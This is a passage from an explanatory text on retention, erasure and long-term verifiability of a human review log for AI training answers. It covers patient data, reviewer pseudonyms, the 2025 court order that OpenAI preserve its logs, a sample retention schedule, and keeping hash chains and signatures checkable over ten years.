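The last row means that if the hospital later finds the question in its own files, nobody can check it against the digest in the log, because the laboratory has deleted $r$. The laboratory could have kept $r$ and deleted only the text, but then someone could again test guesses about the patient against the digest.

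The laboratory can avoid much of this by removing identifying details before anyone reviews the case. Ben needs to know that the patient has kidney disease and is about 70, but he doesn't need her birth date. Reviewers are then also less likely to copy identifying details into their written reasons.

Erasing the question from the review record leaves a separate copy in the training data. Removing what a model has already learned from the question is harder still, since nobody can simply delete one answer from a trained model. The links between entries at least show the laboratory which training data to search.

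### The reviewers' privacy

The log contains personal data about Ben and Chi too. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, about a trainee accountant's exam script, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, and accepted that they are also information about the examiner. Ben's reasons are similar, because they show what he thought and how well he reads. Together with the times, they also show how fast he works and when he takes breaks.

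Ben can ask to see this data, but he can't expect the laboratory to delete a "fail" because it now embarrasses him. The court pointed out in *Nowak* that the right to correct data does not let a candidate improve an exam answer afterwards. By the same logic, Ben could ask the laboratory to correct the record of what he saw on 3 March, as Dov's entry did, but not to change his "fail" to a "pass".

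The laboratory can use pseudonyms in the log, such as "reviewer 214", and keep the register of names separately. Colleagues who consult the log then don't see who made each mistake, but people conducting an inquiry can get the name through a documented request. The laboratory must keep the register for as long as anyone may need to hold a reviewer to account. For remote biometric identification, the log must identify the people who verified a match, so any pseudonyms must be traceable to their names.

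The laboratory will find it harder to decide how much to record about how people work. Start and end times can show that a reviewer approved something after one second, as at Cigna. Recording every click and pause adds little for an inquiry but gives managers a detailed picture of each employee's day. In Germany, works councils have a say in introducing technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which could easily include a review tool with timestamps. A sensible compromise is to keep the start and end times with the decision and delete finer data after a few months, once someone has checked it for signs of nominal review.

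### When a court stops the deletion

A court can also suspend a deletion schedule. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but the order covered them even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

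OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October the court approved an agreement that ended the general duty to save new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved under the order. In November Wang ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

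Users who deleted their chats in the summer of 2025 therefore could not be sure the chats were gone. A laboratory that promises patients erasure by a set date should tell them that a court may delay it. It also needs a way to suspend deletion for some cases without keeping everything. If each case has its own key, the laboratory can mark the key of answer 17 as protected and let the others expire on time. The order against OpenAI was so broad that this design would not have helped much, but a laboratory can more easily propose a narrower order if its system can carry it out.

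In the United States, a party's duty to preserve evidence can begin before any court order, as soon as the party can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Federal courts can impose measures on a party that loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, but the most severe measures require an intent to deprive the other side of the evidence. Deleting a patient's question the day after her lawyer calls looks much more like an attempt to destroy evidence than deleting it under a written schedule, which is another reason to log each deletion with its legal ground.

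Detailed records also give an opponent more to use in a lawsuit. The opponent could cite Chi's remark that Ben "overlooked" the dose as proof that the laboratory employed careless reviewers, although the review tool caused the mistake. Some lawyers would advise reviewers to write less. That would leave less to quote, but if the only entry is "pass", the laboratory will have to rely on Chi's memory to defend the ruling. It would be better to train reviewers to write comments such as "The dose is in the last paragraph", which describe the answer and not a colleague's character.

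With all these duties in mind, the laboratory might adopt a schedule like this one, in which it has chosen most of the periods itself:

| Material | Keep for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries and rubric versions | Ten years after the last model trained on the answer reaches the market | Matches the AI Act's period for technical documentation |
| Answer text and reasons | The same, if they contain nothing about a patient | An inquiry can't check a ruling without them |
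| Patient's question | One year after the ruling | Allows time for an appeal or inquiry |
| Register of reviewers' names | As long as the log entries | Accountability for a decision |
| Clicks and pauses | Three months | One round of checks for nominal review |

A court order or an open inquiry overrides the schedule for the cases it concerns. Data protection authorities might find ten years too long to keep the register of names, and the laboratory would have to show why it still needs the names.

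### Keeping a record readable for ten years

A log that must last ten years will probably outlive some of the software it depends on. Amazon launched its Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) in September 2019. The service kept an append-only journal protected by a hash chain, and customers could check an entry against a digest. In July 2024 Amazon announced the end of the service, and support stopped on 31 July 2025, less than six years after the launch. Amazon suggested that customers move to one of its versions of PostgreSQL, an ordinary database with no built-in hash chain.

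A customer who copied only the current data would have lost the history. Copying the history as plain rows would have preserved it, but without a way to verify it. To verify the old evidence, a customer needed the exported journal in its original form, a digest saved before the shutdown, and a program that could recompute the hashes without Amazon's service. A new log should begin with the old log's last head, as it should after a failure.

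Converting old entries to a new file format causes a similar problem because it changes every digest. The laboratory should keep the original bytes and treat the converted version as a reading copy. It should also keep a description of the format, the verification program and a few worked examples with known results, preferably in plain text.

Signing keys need to be maintained for longer than people expect. To check Ben's signature after ten years, an investigator needs his public key, proof that the key was his, and some assurance that nobody had stolen the matching private key by 3 March. If the laboratory deletes his account details when he leaves, his signature may still be mathematically valid, but nobody will be able to attribute it to him.

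Signature methods can also become insecure over time. In a draft plan from November 2024, NIST proposed to disallow today's common signature methods, such as RSA, after 2035, because a large quantum computer could forge these signatures. Once that is possible, a valid signature under Ben's old key will no longer show that Ben wrote the entry. Before then, the laboratory can hash the whole old log with a current function, sign the result with a current method and send it to the witnesses. Their dated copies then show that Ben's entry existed while forging it was still infeasible.

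If the hash function is becoming weak, the laboratory also has to compute a new digest for each stored document while the old digest can still be trusted. It can't do this for erased content, but nobody will need to check that content again.

Encryption keys pose the opposite risk. The laboratory has encrypted its evidence so that it can't be read without them, so losing a key by accident destroys evidence as thoroughly as erasing it on purpose. The two events must look different in the log. If the question behind answer 17 is unreadable and no entry records its deletion, an investigator should ask what happened to the key.

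Once a year, someone who doesn't administer the log could try to reconstruct a few old cases using only the stored material. They would open the answer, find the rubric, verify the signature and compare the chain with the head held by a witness. This might take an afternoon. If a key or program is missing, the people who know where it went may still work at the organization.
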